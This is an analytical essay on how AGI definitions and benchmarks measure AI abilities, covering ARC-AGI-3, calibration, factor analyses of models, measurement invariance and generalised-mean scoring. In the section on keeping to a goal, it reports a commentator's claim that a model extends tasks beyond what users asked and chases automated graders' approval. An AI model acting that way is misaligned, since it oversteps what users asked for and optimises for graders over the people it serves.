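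The robot test that Laurente-Ticong describes gives some idea of how well current models learn with such aids. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for itself. The researchers then changed the room layout, the lighting and other details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. All nine models got full marks for steering through a warehouse without moving the packages. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack.

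These scores reflect what a model learned in practice, what it could do beforehand, and how well the robot could grip. Grasping was a persistent problem, and in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms. The test is evidence that models can use saved instructions in a changed setting. It doesn't test retention over days, because the saved instructions held the information the models would otherwise have had to remember.

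### Learning an environment without instructions

People often have to work out what to do by trying things, as when they play an unfamiliar video game without instructions. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small interactive environments. A player gets no rules or stated goal and has to discover by acting what the controls do and what counts as success. The score takes efficiency into account, so a system that finishes but needs far more moves than people do will score low.

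When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and on 3 September the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rise took less than six months, which undermines the claim that the March score proved language models fundamentally lacked something.

The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environment and manages what the model can see of its earlier moves. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The standard score is better for comparing companies. The 37-point gap suggests that much of what Astra still lacked was a good way to keep track of what it had already tried, which software outside the model could supply.

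According to the foundation, humans can solve 100% of the environments. As with ARC-AGI-2, this doesn't mean that every person solves every one. Some people pick up a new game in a minute and others give up. Nearly everyone may be willing to press a button and see what happens, but exploring efficiently probably depends heavily on fluid reasoning, in which adults differ a lot.

The closest match to this in the ten-domain list is the card-sorting test of adaptation, but the player in that test at least knows what the task is. A better match is the learning faculty in the DeepMind list, which includes learning from the consequences of one's actions.

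### Noticing that one doesn't know

Most adults would immediately say they have no idea if asked how many tendons attach to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. A version of this question appears in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors report that models had low accuracy on the exam and were poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure.

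An encyclopedia article on the exam *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that, among models from 2025, GPT-5 got 25.3% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21.6% right with an error of 72%. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was roughly 75% for GPT-5 and 94% for Gemini.

Mistakes in the exam may account for a small part of this. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and suggested that around 30% of the official answers could be wrong. A model that confidently gave the correct answer where the official one was wrong would have counted as overconfident.

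Newer systems sometimes recognise their limits. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) reports that a journalist gave several systems papers from South Korea's university entrance exam. The free version of ChatGPT got 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right and two wrong, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Perplexity left two questions blank because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the files. It also got one geometry question wrong, and indicated only afterwards that it had answered without completing a reliable calculation. The test was informal and the systems ran under different conditions, so it shows only that such behaviour occurs.

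The ability to judge what one knows is also partly shared and partly variable. Almost any adult can tell when they know nothing about a subject, but people differ in how well they judge whether a half-remembered date is right. The ten-domain list gives 4 points for avoiding invented answers, and GPT-5 earned none of them. These points measure the ability only indirectly, because a system can earn them by knowing more as well as by recognising when it doesn't know. The DeepMind list makes metacognition a whole faculty, which is one of its clearest advantages here, but validated tests for it are still scarce.

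### Keeping to a goal

Repainting a kitchen requires a person to remember the goal through several days of interruptions and to avoid getting absorbed in other jobs, such as rearranging the cupboards. The ten-domain list covers little of this, because its planning test ends once the plan is written. The DeepMind list includes planning, inhibition, sustained attention, and prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop.

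The CHC-based list has so little about persistence probably because psychologists usually treat it as part of personality and measure it with questionnaires instead of ability tests. Low variation can't explain the gap, since adults differ widely in how well they stick to a task. Factor analysts could have found persistence if they had included suitable measures. The list can therefore omit an ability because researchers study it in another branch of psychology, and a defender of the psychometric definition could fix this by borrowing from that branch.

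Evidence about machines is mixed, and much of it is informal. In the game benchmark from the Kaggle hackathon, Claude Haiku was too persistent and kept building a farm after the goal had changed. The blogger thezvi makes the opposite complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest large model in late November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He finds that it often extends its task beyond what the user asked for, which he calls "mission creep", and thinks it is very good at producing whatever an automated grader would rate highly.

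This is one commentator's judgement, and what he describes may not be a lack of ability. A model that pursues a grader's approval throughout a long task is keeping to a goal, though not the user's. Burnell and colleagues would class that as a propensity, which they leave out of their profile. A test of whether a system can hold on to a goal would have to distinguish losing track of the goal from pursuing a different one.

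### The seven candidates compared

None of the seven clearly meets all three conditions. Common sense was a gap in the older exams, but it is now on both lists, and language models do well at it in writing. Exploring without instructions was also a gap at the start of 2026, but it narrowed within months. Long-term memory remains a serious weakness of models without outside aids, and the psychometric definition covers that weakness. Two candidates might still support the argument. Tracking hidden objects in realistic video is on the ten-domain list only as a small part of perception, and consistency is on neither list. For both, evidence is missing on how many individual adults would pass the same tests and how often they would make mistakes.

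| Ability | Do adults differ little? | Ten-domain list | DeepMind list | Machines in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of hidden objects | Probably, in simple scenes | In part, under visual perception | Yes | Best 2025 models below 60% on IntPhys 2, where chance is 50% |
| Everyday common sense | Yes, for basic facts | Yes, 2 points | Yes | GPT-5 earned full marks; weaker evidence for video |
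| Simple questions right every time | Unknown over many questions | No | No, treated as uncertainty in the score | Top five models: 96–98% on one attempt, 85.8% on average when every answer must be right |
| Remembering new things for days | Nearly all have it, in different amounts | Yes, 10 points | Yes | GPT-5 scored zero; saved notes can help |
| Learning an environment without instructions | Probably not | In part, under adaptation | Yes | Best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% on the standard harness |
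| Noticing that one doesn't know | Only for total ignorance | In part, under avoiding invented answers | Yes | Poor calibration in 2025; some good examples in 2026 |
| Keeping to a goal over a long task | No | Barely, under planning | Yes | Mixed, mostly informal evidence |

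## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

In the digit-span test, an examiner reads out random digits at about one a second, and the person repeats them in the same order. The lists get longer until the person fails, which for most adults happens after about seven digits. A language model with a long context window might repeat a list of 2,000 without a mistake. The person has to remember the digits after hearing them, whereas the model still has the whole list in its input and only needs to copy it, more like someone copying a phone number from a sheet of paper.

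The score of 2,000 is correct as a count of digits but misleading as a measure of short-term memory. The CHC-based and DeepMind definitions both treat test scores as measures of abilities, so both have this problem.

### What makes a test valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call such an ability a construct because they can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what people do. Part of the evidence for construct validity comes from correlations, since tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and less strongly with tests of other abilities. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) explains why both conditions matter for AI. If models that do well on one set of mathematics problems also do well on another, the two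 sets may measure mathematical ability. But if the same models do just as well on geography questions, the scores are evidence only of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

Digit span meets these conditions in people. It correlates with other memory tests, and the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Lawrence Weiss reported in 2015 that general intelligence rises fairly steadily with each extra digit. Psychologists also know some of the ways people do the test, such as repeating the digits under their breath.

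All of this evidence is about people. A model that copies from its context window doesn't rehearse anything, and there is no obvious reason a model that can copy 2,000 digits should reason better than one that can copy 1,000. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, suggest that context window length might be a rough proxy for short-term memory. Window length could well correlate with other scores across models, because newer models tend to have both longer windows and better results. But that correlation would reflect the models' release dates, and it wouldn't show that the window serves the same function as human short-term memory.

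### The same score in two groups

Measurement invariance is the condition that a given score reflects the same ability, in the same way, in two different groups of test-takers. In symbols,

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

To measure the same thing in two groups, a test must give people of equal ability the same chance of any particular score, whichever group they are in. An English vocabulary test doesn't meet this condition for English and French speakers, because a French speaker who knows as many French words as an English speaker knows English ones will still score lower.

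Psychologists usually check invariance in steps, using the factor model. They ask whether the tests depend on the same abilities in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people of equal ability start from the same level. Suppose that among people

digits recalled = 7 + (1.2 × ability) + remainder

with ability measured in standard deviations from the average. Ignoring the remainder, someone who recalls 9.4 digits is two standard deviations above average. Put in the model's 2,000 digits and its short-term memory comes out 1,661 standard deviations above average, which is meaningless. The equation describes how people recall digits, and the model wasn't doing that.

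A failure of invariance can also make a test understate a machine's ability. A child who miscounts the r's in "raspberry" probably has trouble with spelling or counting. GPT-4 had trouble with such questions because of how it takes in text, so its mistakes were weaker evidence about its ability to count.

To test for invariance statistically, researchers need scores from many people and many machines. Hendrycks and colleagues have published AGI Scores for only two models, which is too few to run this test on GPT-5's score of 57%. The DeepMind protocol would supply a large human sample, but researchers would also need scores on the same tests from a large and varied sample of machines.

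Supporters of either definition could reply that they don't need invariance. If the definition requires a machine to solve certain problems and the machine solves them, how it does so is irrelevant. The reply holds as long as the score only describes performance on those problems, but it fails when someone uses the score to predict what else the machine can do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues make such a prediction when they say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many real situations.

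### What a factor is

Some researchers have looked for g itself in machines. Psychologists disagree about what g is in people, and what these researchers could find depends on the answer.

Arthur Jensen argued in *The g Factor* (1998) that g reflects a real cause. He thought that people's brains differ in some general property, such as how quickly or efficiently they process information, and that this property affects performance on every mental test. His evidence included correlations between g and reaction times, brain size and genetic relatedness.

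The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any such property. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small processes, and that how well a person performs one has nothing to do with how well they perform another. Test A draws on 640 of them at random and test B on 360. By chance the tests will share about 230, and if every process counts equally, the correlation is

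230 / √(640 × 360) = 0.48

A general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 predicts the same correlation of 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6). Each loading is the square root of the share of processes that its test uses. An analyst who saw only the scores couldn't tell Thomson's 1,000 unrelated processes from Jensen's single cause.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, whose work the DeepMind paper cites, developed this idea into process overlap theory. They argue that some processes, especially those that control attention and working memory, are used in far more tests than others. A weakness in one of these lowers a person's performance on many kinds of problem, even if the other processes needed work well. In their account, g summarises the results of this overlap but doesn't cause anything, much as a price index summarises prices.

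The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in his 2007 essay *g, a Statistical Myth* that factor analysis will produce a general factor (g) whenever a set of tests all correlate positively, so finding one adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. He also argued that test makers help to create the pattern by keeping tests that correlate with existing ones. In a 2013 reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blogger who writes as Dalliard pointed out that several psychologists had tried hard to build mental tests that did not correlate and had failed. He added that g predicts a wide range of things outside the tests, and that it could be useful in describing people even if no single thing in the brain corresponded to it.

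Dalliard has the better of the argument about where the correlations come from. Spearman found them in school marks before there was an intelligence-testing industry to select for them. But Shalizi is right about the mathematics. If n tests all correlate at r, the largest component of the scores accounts for

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

of the variance. Five tests that correlate at 0.875 give 90%, whatever produced the correlation.

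Each view implies a different interpretation of a general factor in machines. If Jensen is right about people, the factor might also have a single cause in models, but that cause would have to be something that varies between models, such as size, rather than a property of neurons. On the overlap view, the factor would show that models use some of the same processes on different tests, but not that people use those processes too. If the factor is an artefact, "g" is just another name for the average correlation between test scores. None of these views is a reason to think that a machine's g is the same thing as a person's.

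### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have run these analyses with models as the test-takers. An early example, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao, Conway and colleagues, 2023), used 29 language models and 27 tasks. Ryan Burnell later led the DeepMind taxonomy. The models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for most of the differences between models. The researchers called them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word of a text. With so few models, the analysis fitted the data badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect and psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

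Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They began with 3,862 from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed close copies, which left 591. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

They suggest several reasons for the difference. Models don't get tired, so a test can contain thousands of questions, and longer tests give more consistent scores. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a human test battery, because they were all verbal and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Even so, the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

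Later analyses have also mostly found one large factor or component. A principal component is similar to a factor but summarises all the variance, including variance specific to one test or due to chance. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues found that three components accounted for nearly all the variation among 4,576 models on six benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor, with loadings above 0.76 on all ten of its benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the most dominant component of all, but had complete results for only 19 models.

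| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | General factor 66%, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | 4,576 | 6 | Three components: 76%, 15% and 6% |
| Kearns, 2026 | Models on a public leaderboard | 19 | Largest of five factors: 72% of the shared variance |
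| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026 | 19 | 5 | First component 90%, second 7% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some describe all the variance and others only the variance the tests share. But models that do well on one benchmark clearly tend to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One exception appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where a coding test correlated at only 0.04 with a test of hard general knowledge, although some correlations in that comparison may come from as few as five models.

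A strong general factor doesn't mean the models are good at anything. The average score in Ilić and Gignac's sample was 49%, and on arithmetic word problems it was 18%. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose using "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the shared variance in AI systems' performance. By that definition, a group of weak models could show AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same term for a level of performance that a single system either reaches or doesn't, and correlations between models can't show whether a system has reached it.

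### Why models' scores rise together

Model size is one likely cause of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, with the largest gains among models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Kearns suspected that the general factor largely reflected size, and controlled for it. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the correlation, but most of it remained.

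Kearns also built a statistical model that accounts for size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. In this model, the dominant factor split into two, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns presents this as a benefit of combining size and ability in one model, but nearly the same split appeared in a version that kept the S-shaped curve and left out size, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. A general factor that drops from 72% to 41% when the analyst assumes a different curve is weak evidence for a single cause.

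Epoch AI notes that putting models built years apart in one sample also raises the correlations between tests, because such models differ on almost any task. Suppose that older models average 40% on two tests and newer ones 80%, and that within each generation the two scores are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a sample with equal numbers of both generations, the tests correlate at 0.8, but only because developers improved both skills.

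Factor analysts normally treat their sample as representative of some population, but it's hard to say what population these models represent. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the models on offer change quickly. Many models are also closely related because they were made by fine-tuning the same base model, which means training it a little further for some purpose. Jin and colleagues grouped models by which of eight base models they came from, and found roughly the same pattern of components in five groups but different patterns in the other three.

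That finding bears directly on invariance, although it wasn't a formal test of it. If benchmark scores correlate with one another differently in two families of language models, researchers can hardly assume that they correlate the same way in models and people.

### Whether the factors match the human map

Ilić and Gignac tested the match with CHC theory directly by sorting their 12 tests into four of its broad abilities (fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge) and fitting a model with those four factors below a general one. The fit failed, producing two negative variances, which are impossible because a variance is an average of squares. They then explored the data and settled on a general factor and a second factor combining knowledge and reading. Because they chose this structure after seeing the results, it needs confirmation on other data.

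The failure may be partly due to the tests. HellaSwag, for example, describes the start of a scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and asks which of four continuations is most plausible. Ilić and Gignac counted it as a test of fluid reasoning, along with two tests of mathematical problems. It correlated at 0.45 and 0.58 with those two, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous sentences that they had put under reading. Burnell and colleagues had labelled HellaSwag a test of specialist knowledge in 2023, but their analysis grouped it with comprehension. Given such disagreement about what a test measures, a poor match with CHC theory might mean that models have different abilities from people or that the tests are in the wrong groups.

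Some factors also merge in human test results. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which reading and specialist knowledge correlated at 0.91 after allowing for measurement error. A combined factor for the two is therefore less surprising than it looks.

Other results are harder to match to human abilities. The language-modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found has no counterpart in CHC theory, since nobody tests people on how accurately they assign probabilities to the next word in a text. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score lower on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a possible second component, named after Anthropic's Claude models, that is associated with doing well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and perhaps mathematics. It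 is only borderline significant. If it is real, it may reflect what one company chose to train for, which is not what separates broad abilities in people.

Jin and colleagues tried to work out which abilities affect others, not just which ones correlate. Among models derived from four base models, they found that general problem-solving affected instruction-following, which in turn affected advanced mathematics. When they added two more base models, the first link became less clear, but the second held up. They then fine-tuned three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose. The researchers concluded that some apparent progress in mathematics may really be progress in following instructions. A person who sits a mathematics exam can normally follow the instructions already, so the same exam is a purer measure of mathematics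 in people than in models.

### Abilities that all models have, or all lack

An ability that doesn't vary among test-takers can't appear as a factor, whether they are people or models. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), eight models took a 50-question test of crystallised knowledge, and all of them got every question right. The paper gives the odds of this happening by chance as about 1 in 10 to the power of 120, but that assumes the models were guessing. A ceiling effect is more likely, and it left no differences between the models to analyse.

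Factor analysis also misses failures that all the models share. If 500 models all scored zero on storing new long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, a researcher who used factor analysis of their scores to draw up a list of abilities would leave that one out, even though it is one of the models' largest weaknesses.

The most striking differences between people and machines are abilities that all people have and no machine has, or the reverse. Factor analysis can't detect these abilities in data on people alone or models alone, because they don't vary within either group. Combining the groups would add variation, but it wouldn't separate the abilities from one another. If every person can both remember a story for a week and track a hidden ball, and no model can do either, the two abilities correlate perfectly in the combined data. Factor analysis would then treat them as a single ability that only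 distinguishes people from models.

### Which tools a machine may use

People taking a digit-span test are not allowed to write the digits down, because the test would then not measure their memory. Deciding what counts as a notepad for an AI system is harder, since engineers can add or remove nearly any part of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one area covers a weakness in another. Their main example is the very long context window. A programmer can put an entire codebase into it so that the model seems to know the project without having learned anything. They object that this takes a lot of computation and won't scale to weeks of experience. Their other example is search. A model that looks up facts invents fewer of them, but in their view search hides two gaps: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training,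 and it has no growing memory of its own experiences.

The DeepMind protocol lets machines use their built-in tools and gives people the same ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test may still not measure the same ability in both. If both can use a search engine, a history test might measure reading speed in people and the quality of the search software in the machine.

The LessWrong essay *a bad definition of agi* asks why Hendrycks and colleagues allow chain of thought if outside aids are contortions. Chain of thought is text a model writes for itself before it answers, such as the intermediate steps of a sum. It lets the model keep partial results in its context window instead of working everything out at once, much as a person might use pencil and paper. Without it, many models do far worse at mathematics and logic.

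Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the model produces its own chain of thought, whereas a search engine brings in outside information. But that doesn't justify banning a notebook that the model fills in itself. A better rule would forbid any aid that supplies the ability being tested. Schools already follow a similar rule when they allow paper in an algebra exam and a calculator in some physics exams, but ban calculators in mental arithmetic tests. Under this rule, a model could use chain of thought in a test of deduction but not in one of working memory, and it could use its notebook when planning a holiday but not when being tested on what it remembers from last week.

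The rule doesn't settle whether a model should have a notebook during the test. Someone choosing a product cares whether it will remember their preferences, and a working notebook is good enough for that. A researcher who wants to know whether models can learn from experience needs the result without the notebook. Testers can serve both by running the test each way and publishing both scores. The gap between Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two harnesses shows how much the choice can matter.

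### Questions the machine has seen before

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include questions from the test. It breaks measurement invariance in a simple way. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share p of the others right, then

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that has memorised 30% of the questions and can answer 60% of the rest will score 72%. A person who gets the same score without having seen the questions is better at the subject. Such contamination can also distort a factor analysis, because a model that has seen many benchmarks in training will do better on all of them.

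Private questions, recommended in both definitions, prevent a model from memorising particular answers. Testers can also look for memorisation by changing details that shouldn't matter. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed models' results drastically. A child who can solve an arithmetic problem can normally still solve it when the names are changed.

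A test can contain new puzzles without asking a new type of question. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence, in both people and machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, and say that test-takers should ideally not know what type of question to expect. Raven's matrices have been in use since the 1930s, and the web contains many practice puzzles and explanations of the usual rules. Hendrycks and colleagues use private sets of puzzles to test induction, but a model may still have learned how such puzzles work. People can practise too, but few will have seen as much of this material as a model may have.

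Gignac and Szodorai think that current evidence supports "artificial achievement" or expertise more than artificial intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave the matter open, so they call their general factor "artificial general ability". They recall a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed that experts on human intelligence write new IQ tests for computers. In the easier version, programmers could add data and algorithms after learning what the tests were. In the harder one, the computer would have to use what it already had. Ilić and Gignac think that modern language models have met the harder challenge to some extent, since developers know they shouldn't train models on the benchmarks. But they add that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new problems.

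The distinction matters more for some parts of the AGI Score than for others. Advanced Placement exams test what people have learned too, so students are expected to have studied the material beforehand. But the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning are supposed to reward solving problems that the system hasn't learned to solve. To be sure of that, a tester would have to keep inventing new types of problem, since each one could end up in training data once the answers are public.

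## How averages and percentiles can hide a missing ability

Under the ten-domain definition, a system that scores 9 out of 10 in every domain gets an AGI Score of 90%. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, gets the same score.

The two totals match because the AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so a point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in any other. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. An engine with nine perfect parts and no fuel pump would average 90%, but it wouldn't run.

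### Averages that penalise weakness

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with a generalised mean. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, written as numbers from 0 to 1, the generalised mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With an exponent of 1, the generalised mean is the ordinary average. As the exponent falls, low scores pull the result down further. A made-up system that scores 100% in one domain and 25% in another has a generalised mean of 62.5% at exponent 1, 56% at 0.5, 50% at 0 and 40% at −1, approaching 25% as the exponent goes to minus infinity. A system with the same score in every domain gets that score whatever the exponent.

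The formula would divide by zero at exponent 0, but as the exponent approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

GPT-5's ten domain scores average 57%. Averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result, which is the power mean with exponent 0.5, gives 49%. The geometric mean is 0% because it is based on the product of the scores, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

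Fourati's measure averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of scores divided by its width. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati used the earlier scores that put GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, and replaced every zero with one-millionth. Without that replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of the 16% the paper reports.

The table recalculates the results from GPT-5's current scores, changing only the value for long-term memory storage.

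| Memory storage counted as | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0 | Exponent −1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| One-millionth | 57% | 49% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 39% | 9% | 36% |
| 30% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 49% | 54% |

The last row is an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that Fourati uses to show how much fixing one bottleneck would help. The row above it is more of a problem for the measure, because raising memory storage from 0 to 1% adds a tenth of a point to the AGI Score but 14 points to the area. Graders score this domain in whole points out of 10, so they couldn't detect the change.

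### Whether to penalise imbalance

The best argument for a penalty is that abilities depend on one another. An assistant that reasons well but forgets every decision can't run a project for a month, and better reasoning won't fix that. Fourati cites research on children to argue that limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back reasoning.

He also infers from the positive manifold that abilities reinforce each other. This evidence is weaker, because Thomson showed that test scores can correlate merely because the tests draw on some of the same small processes. Even if two abilities do depend on each other, we couldn't infer from that which exponent describes the dependence.

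People can also lack one ability without losing the rest. A deaf adult who signs instead of speaking would score zero for auditory processing, so their geometric mean for general intelligence would be zero too. The area has a similar problem, because full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth give 36%, while a hypothetical system that scores 40% in every domain gets 40%. Few people would choose the second system for a job that didn't depend on the ability the first one lacks.

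Economists had the same argument about averaging countries' scores. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income, and in 2010 the UN switched it from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic has more reason than before to improve its people's health, but under an arithmetic mean the importance of health stays the same however bad health gets.

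The World Bank economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implied. When one component is close to zero, a tiny gain in it can outweigh a large loss elsewhere. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, could have improved its score by raising annual income by 52 cents a person, even if life expectancy fell by a year. Rodríguez answered that the index measures people's opportunities, not what a year of life is worth to them, and that extra income expands those opportunities far more in a poor country. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion agreed that the old formula should not have treated the components as perfect substitutes, but he preferred another replacement with less extreme trade-offs.

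If a machine's memory storage score rose from 1% to 2% while its mathematics score fell from 100% to 50%, the geometric mean of its scores wouldn't change. Fourati wants general intelligence to require a minimum level of competence in every essential domain. A simpler way to require this is to set the minimum and list the domains where a system falls below it.

### Weights and boundaries

The arithmetic mean changes with the weight given to each domain. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%. Doubling the weight of working memory and the two long-term memory domains instead would lower it to 50%.

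GPT-5's geometric mean is zero whenever memory storage has any weight, but it also depends on how the domains are divided. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined long-term memory storage and retrieval into one domain, as DeepMind's taxonomy does, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 in that domain, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine domains would be 54%. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%.

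It also isn't obvious at which level to apply the penalty. Fourati points out that strong parts can hide weak ones within a domain, and recalculates each domain's score from its parts. Because GPT-5 failed the single point for adaptation, its 70% for on-the-spot reasoning drops to 19% with a weighted geometric mean and 5% with an unweighted one. Without the one-millionth floor, seven of the ten domains would drop to zero, since GPT-5 failed at least one part of each. A measure that strict would barely distinguish GPT-5 from a system that could do nothing in those seven domains.

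Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Fourati notes that these scores are closer to the model's area of 24% than to its ordinary average of 58%, and takes this as evidence that the area measures something real. But a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over exponents have no common unit, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The puzzles also test mainly fluid reasoning, whereas GPT-5's area is low mostly because of its memory.

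### When the ability isn't on the list

A generalised mean depends only on the scores included in it. A system could get full marks in ten listed domains and completely lack an eleventh ability that nobody thought to list. Every score in the formula would be 1, so the result would be 100% at every exponent, and the area would also be 100%. Adding the eleventh domain would change the results to those in the right-hand column.

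| Measure | Eleventh ability unlisted | Eleventh ability listed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100% | 91% |
| Exponent 0.5 | 100% | 83% |
| Geometric mean | 100% | 0% |
| Area | 100% | 37% |

A stricter formula lowers the score more when a system is weak in a listed ability, but it can't account for abilities missing from the list. It can even make the omission harder to suspect, because a system that scores 100% on a test designed to penalize weaknesses seems especially unlikely to have any.

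In an appendix, Fourati applies his measure to 17 benchmarks, including tests of science, coding and reading charts, but none tests whether a model remembers anything for days. GPT-5.1, released a few months after GPT-5, has a geometric mean of about 40% on these benchmarks, compared with zero for GPT-5 on the ten domains. Much of the difference comes from what the benchmarks leave out. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an area of 67% on the same benchmarks. Fourati accepts that no such percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

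### Percentiles when nearly everyone gets full marks

Burnell and colleagues propose a percentile for each faculty, which is the share of the human sample that a system outperforms. This works well when people's scores are spread out, but abilities that vary little from person to person produce a ceiling effect.

Suppose 1,000 adults take a 50-question test of an ability that nearly all of them have. 970 get everything right, 20 make one mistake and 10 make a few more. A perfect system outperforms only the 30 people who made a mistake, which puts it at the 3rd percentile. No system can score higher, so none can outperform the median adult. A system that makes one mistake outperforms 10 people and lands at the 1st percentile, just above a system that gets every answer wrong.

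Real tests come close to this. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) describes 12 tasks for AI models, each with three levels of difficulty. At least 30 people aged 20 to 25 also took each level. Every person succeeded at 25 of the 36 levels, so even a perfect model would outperform nobody on them. The human success rate was at least 92% at every level, and participants attributed some of their errors to accidental clicks, so percentiles on tests like these partly reflect how carefully people click.

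The problem may be harder to see when testers combine several tasks into one score for a faculty. Suppose one task is worth 20 points and everyone gets all 20, while a harder one is worth 100 points and people average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. A machine that gets 0 on the easy task and 90 on the hard one has a total of 90, compared with 70 for the average person. If scores follow a bell curve, the machine is at about the 91st percentile for the faculty, although it lacks an ability that every person has.

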